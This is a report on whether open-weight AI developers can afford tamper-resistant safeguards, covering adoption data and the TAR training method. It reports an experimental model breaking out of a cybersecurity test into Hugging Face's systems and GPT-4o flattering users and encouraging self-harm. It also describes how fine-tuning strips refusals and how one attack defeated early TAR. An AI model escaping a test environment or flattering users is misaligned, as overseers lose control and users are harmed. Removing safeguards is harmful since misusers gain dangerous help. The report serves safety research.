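# Competitive pressure against costly safeguards in open-weight AI models

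## Open-weight models, their safeguards and the argument to be tested

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are numbers learned during training that determine what the model writes in reply to a given input, and a large language model has billions of them. The best-known chatbots run on closed-weight models, which stay on the developer's servers and which customers use over the internet. Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight. Their developers post the weights as files, typically on the hosting site Hugging Face, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

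Developers of open-weight models compete for downloads, adaptations and hosted use. Some safety researchers want them to build in safeguards that survive modification of the weights. Such safeguards may make a model less capable or harder to adapt, so a common objection is that a developer that adds one alone will lose users to its rivals and protect nobody, since people with bad intentions will use a rival's model instead. This objection combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

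### What a release permits

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that most developers who publish weights keep back the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still change it, which is much of the appeal. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that open-weight models often cost less than closed ones, and that businesses and researchers like to train them for particular tasks while keeping proprietary data on systems they control.

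People usually change a released model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data to adapt it to a task. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its old discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the same style. If the hospital publishes the result, that model is a derivative, meaning a published model made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting someone else's released model. Other people can then adapt the derivative.

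A developer cannot recall open weights once other people have downloaded them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have stopped offering the files, but it could not have changed or removed the copies already on other people's machines.

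The developer of an open-weight model also cannot apply the protections available in a hosted service. A company that runs its own model can screen what users type and what the model answers, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and cut off customers who break the rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's measures. Some developers publish a filter alongside open weights, but Casper and colleagues call it trivial for a user who holds the model to disable it. According to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek acknowledges in its December 2026 risk policy that the guardrails on its servers do not come with the weights.

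On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency thinks such attacks have become cheaper because hacking software is widely available and attackers combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers trade in illicit access to hosted models, so some of these attackers are not using open weights, and safeguards in open weights would not stop them. The agency added that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its account supports the claim that open models make a familiar sort of crime cheaper, but not the stronger claim that they make new crimes possible. The lower cost is still a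 reason to ask whether the developers of open models could do anything about these attacks.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Any protection that an open-weight developer wants to last must be built into the weights. In this report, a safeguard is a property built into the weights that makes a model refuse to give dangerous help or leaves it unable to do so.

Refusal training, the ordinary safeguard, teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as one for instructions for making a nerve agent. The model may still hold the relevant knowledge, and anyone with the weights and modest skill can remove the safeguard cheaply. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face that their makers had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. In January 2026, Vicens reported in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*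 that researchers had found hundreds of running copies of open models with the guardrails removed. Özcan and colleagues point out that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

Data filtering works earlier, by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. For instance, a developer might remove papers on making viruses more transmissible, so that the finished model would have little knowledge of the subject for anyone to extract. Casper and colleagues find mixed results. Several teams have used filtering to cut a model's knowledge of biological threats substantially, while one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific domains than for very narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking is a hard case because attackers and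 defenders need much of the same knowledge. Even a model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about it when a user supplies a textbook or paper containing the answer.

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate modification of the weights. Suppose two models both refuse to help with a bioweapon, and someone then fine-tunes each of them to comply. If one complies almost at once and the other still refuses after a long and expensive effort, the second has more tamper resistance. Data filtering can raise tamper resistance as a by-product, since training a model on a new subject takes longer than removing its refusals on a subject it has already learned. Tamper-resistance training aims to raise it directly, by training the model so that a safeguard stays in place when others later fine-tune it.

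No known method guarantees that a model's safeguards will survive modification. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic goal is to make harmful modification burdensome. They are unsure whether even that is achievable, because an attack that takes many training steps may still need only minutes and little money. Outside testers have tended to break tamper-resistant models much sooner than the methods' developers reported. The methods that hold up best tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

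Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six organisations mentioned curating data for safety, in anything from a few sentences to a full section. None mentioned tamper-resistance training, and only OpenAI reported testing how its model would behave after hostile fine-tuning. These findings are consistent with competition discouraging such safeguards, and the researchers describe private incentives to develop robust safeguards as currently limited. But the survey does not establish that competition is the cause, because developers may use methods they do not write about, and the methods may not be good enough yet.

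### The argument in five links

Ordinary refusal training does little commercial harm to an open-weight developer because customers who find the refusals a nuisance can easily remove them. A durable safeguard, by contrast, resists modification by everyone, so it may obstruct legitimate customers as well as criminals. The argument against unilateral adoption, meaning adding a safeguard when developers of comparable rival models do not, starts from this problem and has five steps.

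1. The safeguard costs users something. Either the model does worse on legitimate tasks (the capability cost), or users lose part of the gain they would have had from legitimate fine-tuning (the fine-tuning cost).
2. Users notice.
3. A comparable rival exists: another downloadable model good enough for the same use, without the safeguard.
4. Enough users switch to the rival to hurt the developer. This is commercial failure.
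5. Misusers switch too, so the safeguard prevents little harm. This is protective failure.

The argument depends on the safeguard working. If misusers can remove it in an afternoon, they don't need a rival's model, and the developer's first problem is the technical weakness of the safeguard rather than competition.

None of the links is obviously true or false. If a safeguard removes a model's knowledge of how to enhance viruses, a law firm will probably never notice, but a vaccine laboratory might notice quickly, so the loss can be real and still affect very few customers. Users may also overlook a small loss among the other differences between models. How many users a developer can lose before it is harmed depends on how it makes money, which is complicated for a company that gives its main product away. Hedlin cites reports of open-weight developers who struggle to raise capital because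 investors are pessimistic about the economics of free weights. A modest loss of users could matter a good deal to a company that is already financially fragile.

There is at least one clear case of a legitimate user who met a safeguard and went elsewhere. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall recounts in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code on safety grounds. It then did the work with a Chinese open-weight model. The safeguard hindered the user's work, the user noticed immediately, and an alternative was available. But the refusals came from commercial models rather than a tamper-resistant open-weight one, the user was a company with unusual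 expertise in open models, and a single switch doesn't show whether the American developers lost business they cared about. The episode makes the first three links in the argument believable but leaves open whether commercial failure follows.

### Commercial failure and protective failure

A safeguard can still fail when one of the five links is broken, because the links do not quite form a single chain. It can fail to prevent misuse even if it has no drawbacks for users. This requires only a rival model that is good enough for the misuse in question and misusers who are willing to obtain it.

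Suppose a developer filters virology out of its training data. Its customers use the model to write code and summarise documents, so they see no difference and the developer loses no business. But someone who wants help with a pathogen downloads a different model that learned the material, so the filtering prevents very little.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a developer has the most capable open model for hacking and adds a durable safeguard that also hinders legitimate security testing. Security firms switch to a weaker rival that is adequate for their routine work, and other customers follow because the safeguarded model is awkward to fine-tune. An attacker who needs help with a difficult intrusion tries the same rival and finds it inadequate. The developer loses customers, but the safeguard still keeps the attacker from getting the help they need. This is possible because a rival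 can be comparable for some uses and not others, and the uses that bring in customers need not be the ones that worry safety researchers.

A safeguard can also fail partially. One measure of this is displacement, the share of blocked misusers who switch to a comparable rival model. If a safeguard blocks a hundred people and ninety of them switch, displacement is 90 percent and the safeguard has stopped ten. How much that matters depends on what those ten would have done. A related measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with available models and tools. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already available, releasing another adds little risk, and a safeguard on the new model removes little. A release can add much more risk, and a safeguard can remove much more, when the new model is well ahead of everything else, though perhaps not for long.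 Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If open-weight rivals catch up with one another at a similar pace, a safeguard on the leading open model might delay misuse by months.

Several people have made the protective half of the argument without the commercial half. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another judged too dangerous to release, and they conclude that individual developers' safety efforts may not be enough. Hall quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere once capable models are freely available. Both points concern whether to release a model or restrict access to it,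 but they also apply to safeguards, because in each case a misuser would next look for a substitute.

Hedlin is more hopeful and thinks American developers could spread new safeguards to the rest of the world through their own releases. That would weaken the argument, because rivals' models would then have the safeguards too and misusers would have fewer alternatives. But this depends on other developers copying safeguards that may drive users away, or on users preferring the safeguarded models.

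The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. A developer facing commercial failure needs a cheaper safeguard or someone to cover its losses. Neither remedy prevents protective failure while a comparable model without the safeguard remains available, so the developer of that model has to act too.

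## How open-weight developers compete for users and fine-tunes

Downloads bring in no money by themselves. Developers hope that free weights will lead to income somewhere else, or to something other than income.

### What developers gain from free weights

Hosting is the most direct source of income. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many users pay a company to run one for them, and the model's developer is a natural choice. But other companies can download the same weights and sell the same service, which limits what the developer can charge. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the price of its hosted output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the previous price, which was the first list-price rise for an open model according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

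Alibaba sells cloud computing, and a free model can bring customers to it. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that the company distributes Qwen through its cloud platform to businesses in Southeast Asia, Africa and elsewhere. Chipmakers have a similar motive. AMD and NVIDIA each published over 200 new open models in the first eight months of 2026, more than anyone else. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of Hugging Face's data, explains this as a way to demonstrate their chips. NVIDIA loses little when a customer prefers another company's model, as long as that model also runs on NVIDIA hardware.

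Meta makes its money from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in the July 2024 open letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that releasing the Llama models did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business. He wanted outsiders to build tools around Llama that Meta could also use, and did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed platform. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a reason closer to recruitment. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open source was more a cultural act than a commercial one, and that it made a company attractive to people.

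Some developers also want their model to become the standard one that others build on. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* attributes this aim to Alibaba, which kept extending Qwen to new sizes and tasks until developers were reusing it as a general foundation. This gives Alibaba influence but not necessarily revenue, since it doesn't operate most of the products that others build on Qwen.

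The commercial part of the argument against unilateral adoption therefore applies more to some developers than to others. A company that depends on revenue from hosting one flagship model has the most to lose from a safeguard that users dislike. A cloud company can host a rival's model and still charge for the computing, and Meta can lose Llama users without losing advertisers. But all of them still have to care about losing users, because outside tools, recruits and influence depend on people using the model.

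### From a release to a following

Engagement with a new open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's spring report (2026). Models that hold attention longer tend to be ones that other people have built on.

Tool support comes early. Programs that run models have to handle the new model's design, and volunteers convert the weights into less precise versions that fit on cheaper hardware (quantisation). The developer does little of this work itself. According to The AI Wire, the Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models into GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that people who repackage and adapt models had become a distinct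 layer of the market. Among models created in the last year of that period, a single repackaging account had 16.4 percent of downloads, while DeepSeek, the most popular original developer, had 9.6 percent.

Conversions let more people run the model, and some of them fine-tune it. Their derivatives reach users who weren't looking for the original. A translator who wants a model for Portuguese legal documents might download a fine-tune of Qwen, find that it works, and start from Qwen when she later needs one for Spanish. Rai describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which more developers adopt the models, they build more derivatives, and the derivatives draw in new users.

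By the summer of 2026, the cycle no longer seemed to depend on new releases. Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, found 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of the year. The report called Qwen "part of the default workflow" for developers deciding what to fine-tune.

A durable safeguard could interrupt this cycle at the fine-tuning stage. Tamper-resistance training need not stop anyone from converting a model to another format, but if it makes the model even slightly harder to fine-tune, people could build fewer derivatives, which would then attract fewer new users. A modest initial loss could therefore grow. Data filtering looks like less of a threat to adoption, since people should still be able to fine-tune the model on ordinary subjects.

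### Qwen's rise and Meta's decline

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) is the fullest record of this competition. It tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models released since ChatGPT, excluding image generators and the small models that search engines use to compare texts. Up to July 2025, it uses monthly Hugging Face download figures for six leading organisations. Since then, Lambert and Brand have used their own program to record every public model's downloads daily.

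The counts of derivatives rely on a label that uploaders attach to a model to name its parent. They exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and models merely repackaged for local use, so they come closer to measuring fine-tuning than most such counts. The data on hosted use come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models and measures use in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

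Three developers led in new derivatives between December 2023 and February 2026. Mistral had 57 percent in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and fell to 11 percent by February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Cumulative downloads change more slowly because old ones still count. Qwen passed Meta's Llama on that measure in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942 million downloads to Llama's 476 million.

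Shares of hosted use shifted even faster. Meta had 37.4 percent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 and none by August. DeepSeek's share peaked at 75.6 percent in June 2025 and fell to 31.1 percent by January 2026. By then the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2 percent with a model it had released a month earlier.

All of these numbers are rough. Automated testing systems download models many times without anyone using them, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers may count only once. Chinese users often get their models from ModelScope, Alibaba's own hosting site, which the Hugging Face figures leave out. Lambert and Brand think the broad trends hold despite these problems because their various measures agree. But Longpre and colleagues declined to use OpenRouter's data because its users and selection of models are limited, and because it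 overstates the use of models that are hard to get from other hosts.

### How fast users switch

Meta disappeared from the hosted figures within seven months, but it kept about 10 percent of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026, even though it released few models in that time. This is probably because hosted users can switch models much more easily. To try another model on a service like OpenRouter, a developer may only have to change the model name in their code and check that the results are still good. A developer who has fine-tuned Llama would also have to repeat most of the training, testing and deployment work.

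That explanation is probably right but incomplete, and the comparison exaggerates the difference. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures only for each month's ten leading open models, so "zero" means that no Meta model made the list, though Meta's models could still have had some use. The two measures also cover different kinds of model. Llama remains strong in small models such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while hosted use leans towards large ones, where Meta's Llama 4 of April 2025 did badly.

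Fine-tuners were not especially loyal either. Meta's share of new derivatives fell by three quarters in eighteen months, to 10 percent. Because the measure counts only new derivatives, the remaining share shows that some people were still choosing Llama for new work, perhaps because they knew it well or already had the tools for it.

A developer's share of downloads can fall even when its users stay. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an automated analysis and so a weaker source, credits each download to the developer of the original model. By this count, Meta's monthly downloads fell from 50.7 million to 40.8 million in the year to September 2026, while the total for all developers grew 2.8-fold. Those figures imply that Meta's share fell from about 16 percent to under 5 percent. If Meta's downloads had held steady, its share would still have dropped below 6 percent.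 Nearly all of the decline in share came from the growth of other developers' downloads, especially Qwen's.

A developer that adds a safeguard may keep most of its current users, who have reasons to leave a working system alone, and still lose the market. People starting a new project have nothing to rebuild, so they compare the models available that month.

### Counting Qwen's derivatives

Hugging Face's own reports confirm Qwen's lead but give different totals. The spring report, from March 2026, counts more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives. The August report counts 151,448, which is 2.6 times as many as Meta's models had. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the November report, gives more than 170,000. Alibaba itself, however, claimed over 300,000 in August.

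One reason for the gap is that the two companies count activity on different platforms. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) explains that Hugging Face counts activity only on its own site, whereas Alibaba's total of 3 billion downloads includes other platforms such as ModelScope. The article discusses only downloads, but the same difference presumably affects the counts of derivatives.

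The definition of a derivative may matter just as much. Hugging Face noted in its spring report that its count of Qwen derivatives would rise from 113,000 to more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. If the same ratio held in August, the broader definition would raise that month's count from 151,448 to roughly 270,000, most of the way to Alibaba's number even without models from other sites. Alibaba may have used a similar definition, but this is unclear from the published accounts. Either way, Qwen has more derivatives than Google's models, which had 82,506 on Hugging Face in August, and far more than Meta's.

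### The Relative Adoption Metric

Raw download counts are a poor guide to whether a particular release has succeeded, because small models nearly always get more downloads than large ones and because the whole market is growing. Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, to compare a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM = the model's downloads *t* days after release ÷ the downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class, also *t* days after release

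Models are sorted into seven size classes and scored at fixed points from 7 to 365 days after release. Each model's result is divided by that of the tenth-ranked model rather than by the average, so that one runaway success doesn't distort the comparison. A score above 1 means the model is doing better than the tenth-ranked model did at the same age.

Alibaba released Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in February 2026. It had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-ranked model in its size class (1 to 5 billion parameters) had 500,000 at the same age, so Qwen3.5-4B's score is the ratio of the two, 4.8.

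| Days after release | Downloads of Qwen3.5-4B | Tenth-ranked model | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 166,000 | 24,000 | 6.97 |
| 14 | 751,000 | 84,000 | 8.93 |
| 30 | 2.4 million | 500,000 | 4.80 |
| 60 | 6.3 million | 1.5 million | 4.09 |

(The scores are based on unrounded counts, so they differ slightly from what the rounded figures would give.) Downloads kept rising while the score fell, because after the first two weeks the model was growing more slowly than the tenth-ranked model had at the same age. GLM-5, a much larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 4.4 million downloads after 30 days. That is less than twice Qwen3.5-4B's total, but its score was 20.2 because very large models are rarely downloaded so quickly.

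RAM is useful for judging whether a safeguard has driven users away because it compares a safeguarded release with its natural competitors. However, it can't identify the cause of a low score. DeepSeek V3.2 scored only 0.52 at 30 days, which can be explained without a safeguard. The comparison group can also change. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, which publishes current scores, gave GLM-5.3 a score of 3.39 after its first week in September 2026, while GLM-5 had scored 5.93 at the same age. GLM-5.3 scored lower because the baseline had risen, even though it had more downloads, about 410,000 to 362,000.

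### Whether a small lead in performance is decisive

Lambert and Brand suggest that "a small lead in model performance can create a large lead in adoption", because users choose the best model by default. If so, a safeguard that makes a model even slightly less capable could greatly reduce its adoption.

On Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024 and has stayed somewhat ahead. This modest lead coincided with a large shift in use, as the Chinese share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8 percent to more than 70 percent over the 14 months to January 2026.

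But Chinese developers were doing other things that attract users. The AI Wire, drawing on Hugging Face's summer report, attributes Qwen's popularity to steady releases, a wide range of sizes and a permissive licence, and does not list performance as a reason. Quality probably matters to some extent, but the national comparison can't separate its effect from those of the other factors.

The best models are also often not the most popular. Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have all released open models that rank near the top in performance, yet Lambert and Brand themselves find that these companies have only a fraction of the leaders' adoption. Six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models from six competing organisations combined, including OpenAI and NVIDIA. Users may well choose the best model that fits on their own hardware, in which case a narrower version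 of the claim would hold. Testing this would require comparing performance and adoption within each size class, but Lambert and Brand compare performance only between each region's best models.

In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 27 percent named the cost of computing as a challenge of using open models, 18 percent named difficulty with fine-tuning or customising, and 17 percent named inadequate performance. Developers who had abandoned open models differed from those still using them mainly in how often they complained about running and maintaining the models. The survey asked about open models in general, so it provides little direct evidence about switching from one to another. Still, it gives some reason to worry as much about whether a safeguard makes a model harder to fine-tune as about whether it makes the model less capable.

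The claim fits hosted use best. Xiaomi could not have gone from nothing to 27 percent within weeks if users had found it hard to switch, and the lead has kept changing. According to Tunguz, an investor who follows these figures, MiniMax and Kimi overtook DeepSeek, which had dominated early on, and later releases changed the order again. Low prices, as well as quality, can cause such surges. But the top models are now so close in quality that small losses could change their ranking. 凤凰网 reports that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each solved 69 percent of the tasks in a software engineering test called DeepSWE. A safeguard that lowered either model's score by two points would put it behind the other, though nobody has shown how many users would leave as a result.

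### Switching costs and licences

Switching costs are whatever a user has to spend or redo to change models. A team that has fine-tuned a model can reuse its training data, which is often the most valuable part, but has to repeat the training and testing. Many fine-tunes are adapters, small sets of extra weights that work only with the model they were trained on. The team may also need different hardware or serving software, and its lawyers may need to read another licence.

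These costs protect a developer's existing position, but they do less to protect a safeguarded successor. If a developer releases version 4 with a tamper-resistant safeguard, it cannot recall version 3, so existing users, including those who misuse the model, can keep using the old version. Version 3 may be the main competitor to version 4 for a while.

Licences affect the choice because they determine what a business may do with the weights. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences allow nearly anyone to modify a model and sell the result, with few conditions, and many companies' lawyers know them well. CCPIT cites Hugging Face's finding that, of 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters, 59 percent used Apache 2.0 and 22 percent used MIT. None prohibited commercial use. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, which requires the largest companies to ask permission and forbids certain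 uses. Llama still led the market in 2024, and Lambert and Brand list its relatively permissive terms among the reasons for its success. But the terms looked less generous once strong Apache-licensed models were available, and Meta released Muse-Glimmer-30B under Apache 2.0 in 2026.

It is hard to tell how much a licence matters by itself. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under its own licence and still had a strong first week. Download figures may also be least accurate at measuring use by the large companies that care most about licence terms.

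Licence restrictions are a poor substitute for safeguards in the weights. A criminal will ignore a clause against harmful use, while a bank will obey it and may avoid the model if the clause is vague. A developer can therefore lose users over a restriction that stops almost none of the people it was meant to stop.

### Popular small models and dangerous large ones

Most downloads are of small models. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. Hugging Face's count, which covers every kind of model, including simple ones for sorting or searching text, is even more skewed toward small models. The AI Wire reports that models under 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads in that count, and those over 100 billion account for 1 percent.

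Small models are cheap, fast and able to run on ordinary computers, and they are good enough for tagging documents or searching an archive. Download totals overstate the preference for any individual small model, because developers release many more small models and automated tests download them constantly. Hugging Face notes that among the ten most popular models of each size, the typical model with 1 to 9 billion parameters gets only about four times as many downloads as the typical model with more than 100 billion.

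The gravest misuse mostly involves large models because it requires the most capability. Almost any model can write spam, but someone who needs expert help to engineer a pathogen or break into a well-defended network will want the best model available, and larger models are still more capable. On a general performance index that Mozilla cites, the best open model that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the leading model, while the best that fits on one server scores 10 points below. A serious attacker needs only one copy and can rent the hardware. Download counts are therefore a very bad guide to the danger a developer's models pose, though they indicate its popularity reasonably well.

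Some developers, such as Alibaba, could limit the commercial damage by putting costly safeguards on their few largest models and leaving them off the small ones that bring in most of their downloads and derivatives. They would need to check that the small models had not acquired dangerous knowledge from the large ones, since developers often train small models on the output of large ones. They would also have to reconsider which models need safeguards as small models improved.

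DeepSeek is in a harder position because its influence comes from a few large models that people use through hosting providers. It has 47 percent of the tracked downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters. The AI Wire reports that Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters. These companies attract users with the same models that most need safeguards, and users in this part of the market seem to switch fastest.

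## What tamper resistance costs in capability and fine-tuning

Developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have particular reason to ask how much a durable safeguard would reduce a model's capability or hinder fine-tuning, because their users can easily switch models. Researchers have begun to measure these effects on small models, and the results vary greatly between methods.

A safeguard can have four drawbacks. The released model may do worse on ordinary tasks, and it may improve less from legitimate fine-tuning. The developer has to use computing and staff time to build and test the safeguard. Specialists may also lose access to dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and beneficial uses. For example, gene therapy researchers want to know how viruses carry genes into cells, but someone designing a bioweapon might want to know this too.

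### Capability cost and fine-tuning cost

Working out what users lose takes four scores on the same test. Let U₀ be the score of an unprotected model and P₀ the score of the same model with a safeguard. Let U₁ and P₁ be their scores after identical legitimate fine-tuning. Then:

capability cost = U₀ − P₀

fine-tuning cost = (U₁ − U₀) − (P₁ − P₀)

In an invented example, an insurer fine-tunes both models to sort claims and scores them out of 100:

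| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Protected model | 58 | 70 | 12 |

The protected model scores 2 points lower before fine-tuning (60 − 58) and gains 8 points less from it (20 − 12), so the insurer ends up 10 points worse off. Public rankings usually test models as released and would show only the 2-point difference. An insurer that tried only the protected model would see a 12-point improvement and might never learn that the unprotected model would have improved by 20. Fine-tuners can sometimes make up such a loss by training for longer, which takes more computing and time.

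The measured effects of tamper resistance on capability and fine-tuning depend on the test. A model that knows no virology may do as well as ever on general knowledge but badly on questions from virologists. WMDP, the usual test of dangerous knowledge, shows how hard it is to separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge. Its multiple-choice questions avoid truly hazardous information and cover expert knowledge close to it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) gives as one example a question about which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A gene therapist would see a low WMDP score as a loss, even though safety researchers count it as a success.

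### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a form of tamper-resistance training named Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. The idea is to rehearse attacks during training and adjust the model until they stop working. Starting from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, they did the following to restrict its knowledge of a dangerous subject:

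1. They installed an initial safeguard by training the model to turn its internal representations of text on the subject into random noise. On its own, this safeguard gives way to fine-tuning.
2. They simulated an attack by fine-tuning the current model for 64 steps, mostly on dangerous material. This is the inner loop.
3. At points along the attack, they measured how well the attacked model could predict a separate batch of dangerous text.
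4. They went back to the model as it was before the attack and changed its weights so that the same sort of attack would succeed less. This is the outer loop. The same update included a "retain" term, which penalised the model for getting worse at predicting ordinary text or for changing how it represented that text internally.
5. They repeated the process 750 times with a variety of attacks.

The outer loop minimises a weighted sum:

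total loss = λ_TR × (success of the attacks) + λ_retain × (damage to ordinary ability)

The two λ values set the weights of the attack and retain terms. Tamirisa and colleagues gave the attack term four times the weight of the retain term for biology and cybersecurity, and three times for chemistry.

Calculating exactly how a small change in the starting weights alters the result of 64 further training steps would take a great deal of computation. TAR instead approximates the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it can move the original weights in the same direction that would make the attacked model worse at the dangerous subject.

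How well the defence worked depended on how the researchers measured an attack's success. When they trained the model to maximise the attacker's prediction error, it learned to raise the error sharply in the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. They had more success with entropy, which is highest when the model treats every possible next word as equally likely. Training for high entropy eventually held the attacker back through the whole simulated attack.

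### What TAR costs users

Tamirisa and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, excluding those related to the knowledge they were restricting. They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most 500 steps long, and averaged the resulting WMDP scores. Guessing would score 25 percent on either test.

| Restricted subject | General score without TAR | General score with TAR | WMDP score without TAR | WMDP score with TAR, after attacks |
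|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 46.4 | 28.6 |

TAR resisted the attacks but lowered the general capability score by an average of 10.6 points. Four other methods lowered it by between about half a point and just over 2 points, but the attacks restored most of the knowledge they had suppressed. The general score leaves out related subjects, so the 12.6 points lost in the biology experiment came from subjects unrelated to pathogens, such as law and history.

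Much of that loss may be avoidable. In the biology experiment, the initial safeguard alone caused a loss of 7.6 points and the rehearsed attacks alone caused a loss of 4.8, which together nearly account for the full 12.6. Leaving out the initial safeguard barely changed the average score after attacks, but the model could then answer 47 percent of the dangerous questions before anyone had attacked it. A more precise way of suppressing the knowledge at the start might therefore considerably reduce the capability lost to TAR.

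TAR was less effective at making refusals durable. The model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 8.1 to 6.3. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for ordinary refusal training. Few developers would accept such a large drop in quality to lower that rate by only nine percentage points.

There is less evidence on fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on economics texts, a protected model with restricted biology rose from 59.7 to 64.7 on economics questions, and one with restricted chemistry rose from 58.6 to 62.8. Neither recovered much dangerous knowledge. Protected models can therefore still learn, but we can't calculate how much protection reduced their gains without an unprotected model trained on the same texts. For example, protection made no difference to the first model's gain if an unprotected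 model would also have gained 5 points, but halved it if an unprotected model would have gained 10.

When TAR successfully resists an attack, the attacked model tends to lose its general abilities too. Tamirisa and colleagues see this as the attacker's problem, but acknowledge that a legitimate user whose data include some of the restricted material could also end up with a poor model. This is unlikely to affect an economics publisher, but it might affect a hospital fine-tuning on infectious-disease records. The hospital would have trouble checking every record against a list of forbidden topics that the developer may not have published.

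### The developer's expense and the shrinking claim

TAR runs 750 outer steps with a 64-step simulated attack in each, for a total of about 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight NVIDIA A100 processors for their 8-billion-parameter model and say that larger models would pose computational challenges. Longer simulated attacks produced longer-lasting resistance, so a developer can make the resistance more durable by using more computing.

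Tamper resistance also needs people to look for weaknesses. One attack broke earlier versions of TAR by fine-tuning on harmless text before moving to dangerous text. After the researchers added this attack to training, the average WMDP score across all attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2. A commercial developer would have to do this work before each release, because it can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

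Tamirisa and colleagues corrected their work twice. In October 2024 they disclosed in their code repository, *tamper-resistance* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), that the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained much of the knowledge TAR was supposed to restrict. This contamination had left the model vulnerable to certain prompts. They cleaned the data, trained a new model and no longer saw the weakness.

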